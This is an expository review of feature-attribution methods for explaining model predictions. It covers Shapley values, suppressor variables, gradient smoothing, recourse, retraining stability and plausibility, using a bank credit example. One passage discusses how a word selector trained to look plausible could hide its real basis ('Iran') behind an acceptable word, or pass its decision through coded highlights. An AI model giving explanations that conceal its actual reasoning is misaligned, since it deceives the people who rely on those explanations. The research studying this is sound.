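For the running function at (1,1), L is about 3.24 and the distance is √2. A score of 8/3 for x₁ therefore guarantees a derivative of at least 0.37, and the true derivative is 4. For g, L is 16, so the bound does not guarantee the derivative's sign. A developer who could certify that L was below 3.7 would rule out g and could rely on the sign of the score.

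Such certificates may be realistic for some models. Günther and colleagues cite computer vision work that trained accurate classifiers with low curvature. They also note that nobody yet knows how low the curvature must be for an explanation to be useful. Their definition counts any reduction in complexity, however small, so a positive result guarantees little.

### Relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

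Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection, that Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant to a prediction. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are and contains no unnecessary conditions. "If income is high, approve" could be such a rule. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and that a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such problems can occur in yes/no functions with any number of variables, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

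Shapley values can give a nonzero score to a feature that is irrelevant to a decision. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and all four combinations of these features are equally common. An applicant has a high income but no guarantor. Her income guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. When absent features are averaged out, the Shapley values are 3/8 for income and −1/8 for the guarantor.

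A worse case is a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. At (1,1), x₁ alone determines the output, but x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has one of −1/2. Setting x₁ to 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if x₂ is unknown and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if x₂ is known. These two effects cancel, so x₁ gets no attribution.

The problem comes partly from averaging the numbers 0, 1 and 4. If we instead explain whether the output equals 1, the Shapley values become 1/2 and 0, consistent with the features' relevance. This fix does not always work, as the result for yes/no functions shows.

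*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation, and suggests that the flaw comes from counting sets of features that should be excluded. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the natural objection that relevance and Shapley values are different measures. It argues that a feature can be all-important for a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, and that earlier researchers justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

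That claim is ambiguous. In the last example, x₂ has no influence when x₁ is 1 but has some when x₁ is 0. The dummy axiom covers only features that never have any influence, so the Shapley value does not violate it. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that readers should not take a zero to mean that a feature played no part in the decision. But the examples do not show that the whole concept is flawed, since relevance concerns what guarantees the output, while the Shapley value averages changes in the expected output.

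### Features that matter to the model and not to the world

An attribution that describes the model perfectly can still mislead someone who wants to learn about what the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues explain this with *suppressor variables*, features that have no statistical association with the target but help the model remove irrelevant variation from other features. Suppose the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then receives a nonzero score, although it does not predict the disease by itself.

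Their main example has a target Z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and two features,

X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are normal noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ contains nothing about Z, but it does contain information about the noise in X₁. The best linear classifier therefore has weights in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71 when scaled to length 1, so the uninformative feature gets the larger weight. It earns it, too: adding X₂ raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 97%.

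Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property*, which requires any feature with a nonzero score to be statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all violate it. Faithfulness tests do not detect the problem, because removing X₂ does make the classifier worse. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such attributions cannot safely guide scientific discovery or decisions about what to change in the real world. A high score for a protected attribute is also ambiguous, since the model might be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

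Their preferred methods look at the data as well as the model. The *Pattern* approach relates each feature separately to the output of a fitted linear model. In the example, the covariance of X₂ with the output is proportional to

c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0,

so X₂ gets a score of zero. Later versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to nonlinear models, and have the association property under stated conditions.

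A score of zero for X₂ correctly describes its relation to the target but not its effect on the classifier, whose linear score drops by 0.71 for each unit increase in X₂. Local quantitative faithfulness requires a score of −0.71, and the statistical association property requires zero, so no single number can satisfy both. A doctor looking for causes of a disease has reason to want the zero, but an auditor checking whether a patient's recorded age changes her result needs the −0.71.

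## Faithfulness and stability

A refused applicant has good reason to distrust an explanation that changes when nothing important has changed. If she corrects her income by one dollar and gets a different list of reasons, the explanation lacks *input stability*. If the bank retrains its model on the same data and the list changes, the explanation lacks *retraining stability*.

An explanation can be stable across inputs but not across retraining. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record the bank holds. The model 2x₁ has the same gradient, (2, 0), for every applicant, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable across inputs. But retraining could produce the model 2x₂, which makes the same prediction for every record but has gradient (0, 2), so all the attribution shifts from x₁ to x₂.

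### Measuring input stability

Yeh and colleagues measure input stability by *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the attribution φ within a distance r of the input:

SENS(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A related measure, the *local Lipschitz constant*, divides each change in the attribution by the change in the input:

LIPS(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same y, except x itself.

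Within radius r of an input, max-sensitivity is at most r times the local Lipschitz constant. The two differ most where an attribution jumps. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a gradient of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. At x = 0.999, a step of just over 0.001 changes the gradient from 1 to 0, so the Lipschitz constant is about 1,000. It grows without limit as x approaches 1, while max-sensitivity stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays bounded in such cases and because they can estimate it by sampling nearby inputs.

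For the running function 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ with baseline (0,0), the per-unit scores of the four methods have simple formulas:

| Attribution | Per-unit scores at (x₁, x₂) | Max-sensitivity at (1,1), r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2 + 2x₁x₂, x₁²) | 0.335 |
| Occlusion | (2 + x₁x₂, x₁²) | 0.238 |
| Shapley value | (2 + x₁x₂/2, x₁²/2) | 0.119 |
| Integrated gradients | (2 + 2x₁x₂/3, x₁²/3) | 0.112 |
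| Always (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 0 |

The explanation in the last row is perfectly stable because it ignores both the input and the model. It equals the gradient at (1, 1), so a faithfulness test at that input alone would not detect the problem. At (1, −1.5), where the gradient is (−1, 1), it still gives x₁ a score of 4. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always minimises max-sensitivity, so stability cannot be a goal by itself.

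Max-sensitivity also favors explanations with small scores. Dividing every score by ten divides max-sensitivity by ten, although the ranking of the features stays the same. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale each explanation to length 1 before measuring its max-sensitivity.

### When smoothing improves both

The case that faithfulness and stability are compatible rests on smoothing. Yeh and colleagues replace an attribution with a weighted average of the attributions at nearby inputs z:

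φₖ(x) = ∫ φ(z) k(x, z) dz.

If φ is the gradient and the weights k follow a normal distribution around x, this is SmoothGrad. Their Theorem 4.1 limits the max-sensitivity of the result:

SENS(φₖ, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS(φ, z, r) k(x, z) dz.

The result holds because, if the weights depend only on z − x, moving the input by u moves every point in the average by u. The attribution at each point then changes by at most the max-sensitivity at that point, and the length of the average change is at most the average length of the changes.

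So smoothing never raises max-sensitivity above its local average, but it can raise max-sensitivity above its original value at x. The gradient of 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is constant at zero near x = 2, so its max-sensitivity there is zero for r = 0.1. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.159 at x = 2 and 0.184 at x = 1.9, so its max-sensitivity at x = 2 is 0.025. The local average of the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0.048, because some of the noisy copies land near x = 1, where the gradient jumps.

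Smoothing may also leave stability unchanged. SmoothGrad's scores for the running function are (2 + 2x₁x₂, x₁² + σ²), which vary with the input exactly as the gradient does, so its max-sensitivity at (1,1) is 0.335 for every σ. But the added σ² makes the score for x₂ less accurate for small changes.

Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity, the average squared gap between predicted and actual changes in the output. Write D(z) = f(z) − f(z − I) for the fall in output when the perturbation I is applied at z. The theorem uses two ratios, averaging over I and over nearby z:

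C₁ = E[ (D(z) − D(x))² ] / E[ (I·φ(z) − D(x))² ],

C₂ = E[ (average over z of I·φ(z) − D(x))² ] / E[ (I·φ(z) − D(x))² ],

each taken at the x where it is largest. C₁ is small if the model responds to the perturbation in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, while the attributions there make large errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors have different signs and cancel. The theorem states that

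INFD(φₖ, x) ≤ [ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) ] · ∫ INFD(φ, z) k(x, z) dz.

The printed condition for this result, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), is too weak. At C₁ = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2√C₁ is −0.41, and the theorem would bound a squared error by a negative number. The proof divides by this factor, so it works only if C₁ is below 1/4. Applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors fixes this and gives a better factor, C₂/(1 − √C₁)², which holds for every C₁ below 1.

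Even the repaired theorem does not cover the gradient tested on vanishingly small steps, because I·φ(z) and D(z) are then practically equal and C₁ approaches 1. Smoothing cannot improve the gradient in this case anyway, since the gradient already has the lowest possible infidelity for such steps.

Smoothing helps when the attribution picks up detail much finer than the changes a user cares about. For example, the tiny ripple in the running function turned its gradient at (1,1) into (−6, 1). Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.39, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.6. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 averages the ripple away and predicts a fall of 0.4, so its squared error is about 0.0001, against 0.98 for the gradient. SmoothGrad is also far more stable, since the gradient's score for x₁ swings between −6 and 14 within 0.0004 of the input.

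Yeh and colleagues prove in Theorem C.1 that an attribution much more sensitive than its model must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. Let A be the largest average change in the predicted fall I·φ when the input moves by up to r. Let B be the largest change in the output over the same moves, and B′ the corresponding change around the altered input x − I. Then at some input within r of x, the infidelity is at least

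( (A − B − B′) / 2 )².

If the predictions vary widely while the outputs they should match barely change, some of the predictions must be wrong. For the rippled function, with r = 0.0005 and a perturbation that lowers x₁ by 0.1, A is 2 and B + B′ is less than 0.01, so the gradient's infidelity is at least 0.99 somewhere in that region.

The theorem needs A to be at least B + B′, a condition its statement omits. For a linear model explained by its own weights, A is zero and the infidelity is zero everywhere. But B is positive, so the difference A − (B + B′) is negative, and squaring it would give a positive lower bound on the infidelity.

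### What the experiments found

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues measured both properties on images, with r = 0.1 for each pixel. These are their results for per-unit scores on MNIST, where the perturbation for infidelity was the difference to a noisy baseline:

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 |
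| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Minimiser of infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Because the explanations have length 1, a change of 0.86 corresponds to a turn of about 51 degrees, and 0.23 to about 13 degrees. The true maxima are probably larger, because Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random nearby images for each input, and in 784 dimensions random images will rarely come close to the one that changes the explanation most.

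Smoothing did not always improve stability. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the gradient's infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left its max-sensitivity at 1.15. On ImageNet, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, and so the most faithful by that measure, was also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33.

When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. A result from Han and colleagues explains this pattern for normal noise, where the best attribution is SmoothGrad with the same amount of noise as the test. When SmoothGrad uses more noise than that, it averages over a wider region than the user is asking about. At (1,1), if the test perturbs each feature of the running function with a standard deviation of 0.5, SmoothGrad's infidelity is 0.484 with no smoothing, 0.469 at σ = 0.5, 0.609 at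 σ = 1 and 3.98 at σ = 2.

Yeh and colleagues also found that the gradient had lower max-sensitivity and infidelity on a network given adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to fool it. Compared with an ordinary MNIST network, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Their theoretical explanation is that the trained model has lower curvature. If a model's slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient's max-sensitivity over inputs within distance r is at most L·r, and low curvature also limits its infidelity.

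One argument that adversarial training reduces curvature is that the loss it minimises is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep slopes and for curvature. But this upper bound can be large even when the loss being minimised is small, so the argument is a plausible explanation, not a proof.

These numbers are hard to interpret because a network with a flatter output has lower infidelity even if its explanations are no better. The minimiser's infidelity, the lowest in the comparison, also fell, from 0.46 to 0.06. The gradient's infidelity was 5.3 times the minimiser's for the ordinary network and 6 times for the adversarially trained one, so it did not improve relative to what was achievable.

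The drop in max-sensitivity may have a similar cause. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so a value of 2.32 suggests that the attribution vectors were not scaled to length 1. (The main experiments give 0.56 for what appears to be the same quantity.) A flatter network has smaller gradients, and without scaling, they change less for that reason alone.

### An explanation more stable than its model

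*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* argues that faithfulness conflicts with stability, because a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour changes between two nearby inputs. The gradient is the only locally quantitatively faithful explanation, so the model alone determines how stable that explanation is.

A short calculation shows what extra stability costs. Let M be the gradient's max-sensitivity at x, and let m be the max-sensitivity of some other attribution s, both for the same r. Between x and the nearby point y where the gradient has changed by M,

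M ≤ ‖∇f(y) − s(y)‖ + ‖s(y) − s(x)‖ + ‖s(x) − ∇f(x)‖.

The middle term is at most m, so the attribution differs from the gradient by at least (M − m)/2 at x or at y. By Theorem C.1, an attribution that changes much more than the output must be unfaithful on some larger perturbations. The bound here is the counterpart for small perturbations, where an attribution that changes much less than the gradient must be unfaithful on some of them. For the running function at (1,1), M = 0.335, so any constant attribution differs from the gradient by at least about 0.17 somewhere within 0.1 of that point. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x), every continuous attribution differs from the gradient by nearly 1/2 at some points arbitrarily close to x = 1.

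*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) studies attacks on explanations and reaches a similar view. Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without a loss of faithfulness. For other models, kernel smoothing makes explanations more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

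These results are consistent with those of Yeh and colleagues, who found that infidelity on MNIST first falls and then rises as smoothing increases. The amount of smoothing that minimizes infidelity depends on the perturbations used in the test. For vanishingly small perturbations, that amount is zero, and any smoothing that changes the scores makes them less faithful.

Another way to describe the cost is that smoothing explains a different model. SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the model one gets by averaging f over noisy copies of the input. For the running function, that averaged model is

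2x₁ + (x₁² + σ²)x₂,

and SmoothGrad is perfectly faithful to it. If the bank made its decisions with the averaged model, there would be no conflict. Yeh and colleagues mention this option, and note research suggesting that such averaging also makes predictions more robust.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, also recommend changing the model. They attribute the graininess of gradient maps to the sharp corner of the unit max(0, z), and argue that methods such as SmoothGrad hide the grain by explaining a smoother substitute for the model. They trained image classifiers with rounded versions of the unit on three datasets, with ten training runs for each setting. The rounder the corner, the less fine detail the gradient maps contained on average.

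Only someone who can still retrain the model can use this approach. It also measures how much neighbouring pixels differ within one map, whereas max-sensitivity measures how much the map differs between neighbouring inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues link fine detail in the map to sharp changes in the model, but only for data such as images, in which neighbouring features are highly correlated.

Stabilising an explanation sometimes reduces its measured faithfulness only slightly. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes MeTFA, a stabilising method. For two ways of making heat maps, MeTFA slightly worsened the results on the deletion and insertion tests, though a score combining the two stayed about the same. On the paper's own versions of these tests, which take robustness into account, the results were clearly better with MeTFA. Whether stabilising reduced faithfulness therefore depends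 on which tests one accepts.

### Advice that cannot change smoothly

Many people want an explanation to tell them what to change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that this goal can conflict with even a very weak form of stability, which requires only that the attribution be continuous, with no limit on how fast it changes.

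Their definition of usefulness is lenient as well. Suppose a user at x can move a distance of at most δ, possibly under other constraints such as not being able to change her age. A function u(x, y) measures how much she gains by moving to y, and she is satisfied if the gain is at least τ. An attribution is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a satisfactory y is within reach, it points towards one:

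φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some satisfactory y.

Any satisfactory y will do, and the length of φ does not matter. If nothing within reach would satisfy her, φ can be anything.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any δ > 0 and τ, and any measure of gain that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both continuous and recourse sensitive. (They exclude trivial cases, such as users who are already satisfied where they are.)

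A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let f(x) = x², and suppose users can move by at most 1 and want to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left by 1 raises the output by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x ≤ 1/4. Moving right by 1 raises it by 1 + 2x, which is enough if x ≥ −1/4. The score must therefore be negative below −1/4, where only a move to the left works, and positive above 1/4, where only a move to the right works. A continuous score must then equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though every user there can reach her goal. The same problem arises in the running function around x₁ = −1 when x₂ is fixed at 1, since the function then equals (x₁ + 1)² − 1.

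The paper's practical example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. The model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equal, every slope is zero and a gradient map is blank, although making the background either darker or lighter would solve the problem. On a rejected picture of this kind, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all failed to point to a solution. One version of LIME marked every pixel for brightening, which would leave the contrast unchanged. (One of the authors had spent some time failing to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card.)

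Another of their counterexamples overstates the failure of integrated gradients. A user wants to lower the output of exp(−x²), and the baseline is 0. The contribution score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of zero. Contribution scores are not directions, and reading this one as a direction would send users left even when they can lower the output only by moving right. Dividing the score by x gives the average slope between the baseline and the input, and moving against that slope lowers the output everywhere except at x = 0, where the theorem makes failure unavoidable.

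The theorem shows that stability conflicts with a use people expect faithful attributions to serve, not with faithfulness itself. For example, the gradient of x² is 2x, which is locally quantitatively faithful and changes smoothly. At x = 0 the gradient is 0, which is correct because tiny changes there have almost no effect.

Some models avoid the problem. If the inputs that receive the decision a user wants form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line between any two of them also receives that decision, then an attribution that points to the nearest such input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. A linear credit score with a pass mark satisfies this condition. Fokkema and colleagues expect most other models in use to have inputs where the problem arises.

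When they have to choose, they put recourse first, since that is the explanation's purpose. They also consider giving users several directions instead of one. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle. A method that points to the nearest point on the boundary would give opposite advice to two applicants just on either side of the centre, whereas a list of all the boundary points within reach would be almost the same for both.

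A list of options can still change abruptly. In the example with x², a user at 0.25 can reach her goal by moving left to −0.75, but a user at 0.26 cannot reach hers by moving left. Both can still reach their goals by moving right, so they do not get opposite advice. This seems better than a single recommended direction that flips, although a long list is harder to act on.

### What can be guaranteed

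A stability guarantee limits max-sensitivity for every nearby input, including any an attacker might choose. The curvature bound L·r is such a guarantee. At (1,1), it limits the change in the running example's gradient to 0.35 within a distance of 0.1, and the actual maximum is 0.335. Networks built from max(0, z) units have corners, so no finite L exists for them.

Smoothing provides a guarantee without any limit on curvature. Fokkema and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that SmoothGrad and a continuous variant of LIME have bounded Lipschitz constants. For SmoothGrad, a bound is easy to derive. If the gradient is never longer than G, then

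SENS(SmoothGrad, x, r) ≤ √(2/π) · G·r/σ, or about 0.8·G·r/σ.

When two inputs are close together, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap almost completely, and only the part that does not overlap can make the averages differ.

For 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where G = 1, a noise level of σ = 1 guarantees that the explanation changes by at most 0.08 within r = 0.1. Lowering this bound to 0.01 would take σ = 8, and the explanation would then describe the average slope over a range far wider than the interval in which the function changes. The formula also applies only to the exact average, whereas software that draws fresh noise each time can return slightly different scores for the same input.

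Sampling gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee without requiring knowledge of the model's slopes. Suppose an auditor draws 59 random applications near the applicant's, and all of them have the same top-ranked reason as hers. If fewer than 95% of nearby applications shared that reason, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of nearby applications share it. This is enough for an applicant worried about rounding errors, but not for protection against an attacker, who will look for the exceptions.

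Training can also make a feature ranking harder to disturb. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes a training method called R2ET and measures the share of the top eight features that remain in the top eight after an attack on the explanation. With R2ET, the share for gradient explanations rose from 87.6% to 92.1% on the census dataset Adult and from 84.2% to 92.0% on COMPAS, but fell from 83.0% to 80.4% on Bank. Stability for one explanation method did not always carry over to another. On Adult, the share for integrated gradients fell from 71.8% to 54.0%.

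### Retraining with correlated features

None of these guarantees applies when the model itself changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
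- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, so "decisive" is a clearer word for it.

Their theorem also assumes what they call the Rashomon property, named after the observation that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The property requires that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j scores higher than k and another in which k scores higher than j. If so, no ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive all at once.

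The proof is short. A decisive ranking puts one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for every model. But some model scores k above j, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, the running function 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ and the model 2x₂ + x₂²x₁ make the same prediction for every record. But at (1,1), integrated gradients gives (8/3, 1/3) for the first and (1/3, 8/3) for the second. The proof uses only the reversal, so it applies to explanations of a single prediction as well as to overall importance.

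The contradiction comes mostly from the definition of stability, which forbids any change between models. Any two models that score a pair of features in opposite orders are therefore enough to produce it, whether or not the features are correlated. Correlation gives a reason to expect such reversals from ordinary retraining. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each ranks higher half the time, and two training runs rank them in opposite orders half the time. Caraker and colleagues illustrate this with a credit model whose main reason for refusal switches between income and the debt-to-income ratio, depending on the random seed.

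Real features are rarely interchangeable, and the measured effects are smaller. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations with correlated features, individual models ranked a pair of features differently 16% to 19% of the time. They also derive that gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, should favour one of two features with correlation ρ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 5.26, but the measured factors for trees of depth 1, 3 and 6 were 1.99, 1.30 and 1.90. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. They also report some instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

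The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up decisiveness. It trains M models independently, averages their importance scores and reports a tie where the averages do not clearly differ. One test for a tie divides the average difference between two features' scores by its standard error and counts the pair as unstable if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96. In the simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreements about the order of features to 3–4%. Pairs with close scores need many more models. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and the paper's formula recommends about 120.

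DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, which is convenient but limits what the averages mean. If training produces the two versions of the running function equally often, the average attribution is (3/2, 3/2). This fairly summarizes what such training tends to produce, but it misdescribes both models, since in each one feature's score is eight times the other's. If a bank refuses an applicant based on one model, an average over models the bank never used does not explain the refusal. Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that people who need to explain a specific model report its own scores with a warning about instability.

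They also claim that every method produces either an unstable ranking from a single model or a stable ranking with ties, and that DASH is the best unbiased method of the stable kind. They acknowledge that this classification leaves out methods that return probabilities or sets. A bank could report, for example, that income outranks debt in 60% of retrained models, which is more informative than a tie. The proof that DASH is best uses a variance limit that is exact only if the scores are normally distributed across models. If extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the median can be more stable than the average, and they recommend using it then.

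The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. They report that they checked the framework with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, in 305 theorems based on 16 axioms. The central theorem requires only the Rashomon property, not the axioms, and is short enough to check by eye. The results about gradient boosting depend on the axioms. Lean can confirm that these results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real training. The measured factors suggest that they describe it only roughly.

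## Plausibility, and whether all three properties can hold at once

A refused applicant usually cannot test whether the bank's explanation is faithful, and she may never see a second one to compare it with, but she can judge whether it sounds right. Plausibility therefore depends on her expectations as well as on the attribution scores.

### How researchers measure plausibility

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two common measures of plausibility for models that classify text. Researchers either compare the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, or ask people what they think of the explanation. To illustrate the comparison, suppose a loan officer marks missed payments and debt as the grounds for a refusal, and the explanation lists missed payments and postcode. The lists share one of three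 distinct features, an overlap of 1/3. For images, the Pointing Game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object an annotator outlined.

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls agreement with human explanations "coherence" and distinguishes it from faithfulness. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how much the two can differ. They trained a sparse linear classifier on handwritten digits and explained it by multiplying each weight by the pixel's value, which describes a linear model exactly. The classifier's accuracy was 79.51%, and the explanations' Pointing Game score was 100%. They then gave the top-left pixel a large weight that raised the scores of all ten digits equally. Every prediction stayed the same, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0% because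 the pixel with the highest attribution was now always in the corner.

That result depends on explaining one digit's score in isolation. The classifier picks the digit with the highest score, and the corner pixel's contribution cancels out of the difference between any two scores. An explanation of why the model chose 7 over 1 would therefore give the corner pixel zero, which is both faithful and plausible, so some implausible explanations result from explaining the wrong output.

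Others are harder to repair. Wang and Wang took VGG-16, a standard image network, with random, untrained weights. It classified 0.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, but 99.96% after they altered each photograph by an amount too small for people to see. People can't see the evidence behind those predictions, so a faithful heat map need not look sensible to them.

A heat map can also look sensible when the model is broken. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image classifier and compared its explanations before and after. For the gradient, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.17, but it was 0.57 when they ignored the scores' signs, so the heat map kept much of its original pattern.

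Plausibility ratings also vary with the audience, so a score means little unless the study describes who gave it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates the evidence extracted from a model, such as a gradient, from the meaning that a reader gives it, so the same evidence can convince one reader and not another. An article on the OECD's AI website, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, notes that what is clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge or a regulator. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), people who work closely with AI may prefer a more faithful explanation even if it is complex, while others may prefer a shorter and clearer one.

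### Whether to aim for plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg think that pursuing plausibility is an ethical mistake. People explain things to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, among other reasons. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right, but an explanation designed to be plausible is meant to persuade. If the model is wrong, such an explanation hides the error that a faithful one would have exposed. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference to that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

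Their main example is a type of text classifier in which a selector picks some of the words and a predictor sees only those. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input. Suppose developers train the selector to imitate human highlights, and it receives a favourable review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer was disappointed only by the film's length. In the training data, "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does, but human annotators would avoid giving it as a reason. The selector can predict "negative" from "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", so the error looks to the reader like a harmless case of giving one word too much weight.

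This case is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selectors could be passing on hidden decisions. They trained another classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one selection method, it was right 69% of the time on film reviews with two possible labels, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% of the time on news stories with four, where guessing would give 25%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the model's own predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

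They do not consider faithfulness enough, because a highlight that carries a secret code is faithful by the usual standard but useless to a reader. They also want readers' interpretation of an explanation to match what the model did, which they call aligned faithfulness. An explanation can meet this standard and still have low plausibility, since a reader can understand the model's reason and still think it is a bad one.

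The opposing view is that an explanation people cannot accept or use has failed. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) consider the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and argue that whether to favor faithfulness or plausibility depends on the use. In medicine, finance and law, they put faithfulness first. Their example is a physician who trusts a prediction of epilepsy because the explanation cites blood counts, when the model relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit. For teaching and storytelling, they give more weight to plausibility. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from an account of how the model retrieved the answer.

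The student wants to understand factorials, not the model, so the multiplication is a lesson in arithmetic. Her case therefore does not show that an unfaithful explanation of a model can be good enough. Rizzo and colleagues take a middle position and hold that explanations must be faithful, while plausibility is important but not indispensable.

Much of the dispute comes from using "plausible" both for explanations that people can understand and for explanations that they agree with. An explanation that nobody can understand fails its purpose, but this is not a reason to prefer explanations that people agree with. An applicant who learns that the bank marked her down for the day on which she applied will find the reason absurd, but she needs to know it to complain.

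### A study that measured usefulness

In a 2019 study that might be taken as evidence about plausibility, Yeh and colleagues showed 16 people explanations of bird-and-frog classifiers. They describe the study as a check on whether infidelity matches human intuitions. To establish whether each classifier used the image or the caption, they tested it on each alone. One classifier was right 90% of the time with only the image and 50% with only the caption, while the other was right 98% of the time with only the caption and 50% with only the image.

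| Explanation | Infidelity | People who named the right half |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Minimiser of infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Lower infidelity goes with higher accuracy in every row, but most of this pattern is noise. Each person judged two classifiers with each explanation, so every percentage comes from 32 answers. The top three rows had 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, no better than chance. The last row had 28, which puts the true rate between about 71% and 96%, well above chance.

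The study measured usefulness, because people had to infer a fact about the classifier and the researchers could check the answer. To measure plausibility, the researchers would have asked people how convincing each explanation was. If an explanation of the caption-reading classifier had neatly outlined the bird, people might well have rated it highly, even though it would have led them to the wrong answer.

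### When all three properties hold

Some models have explanations that are faithful, stable and plausible, so no theorem can show that the three properties always conflict. Suppose a bank's credit score is 3·income − 2·debt, in standardised units. The gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant. It is faithful because it gives every change in the score exactly, stable because its max-sensitivity is zero, and plausible to a loan officer who expects income to raise the score and debt to lower it.

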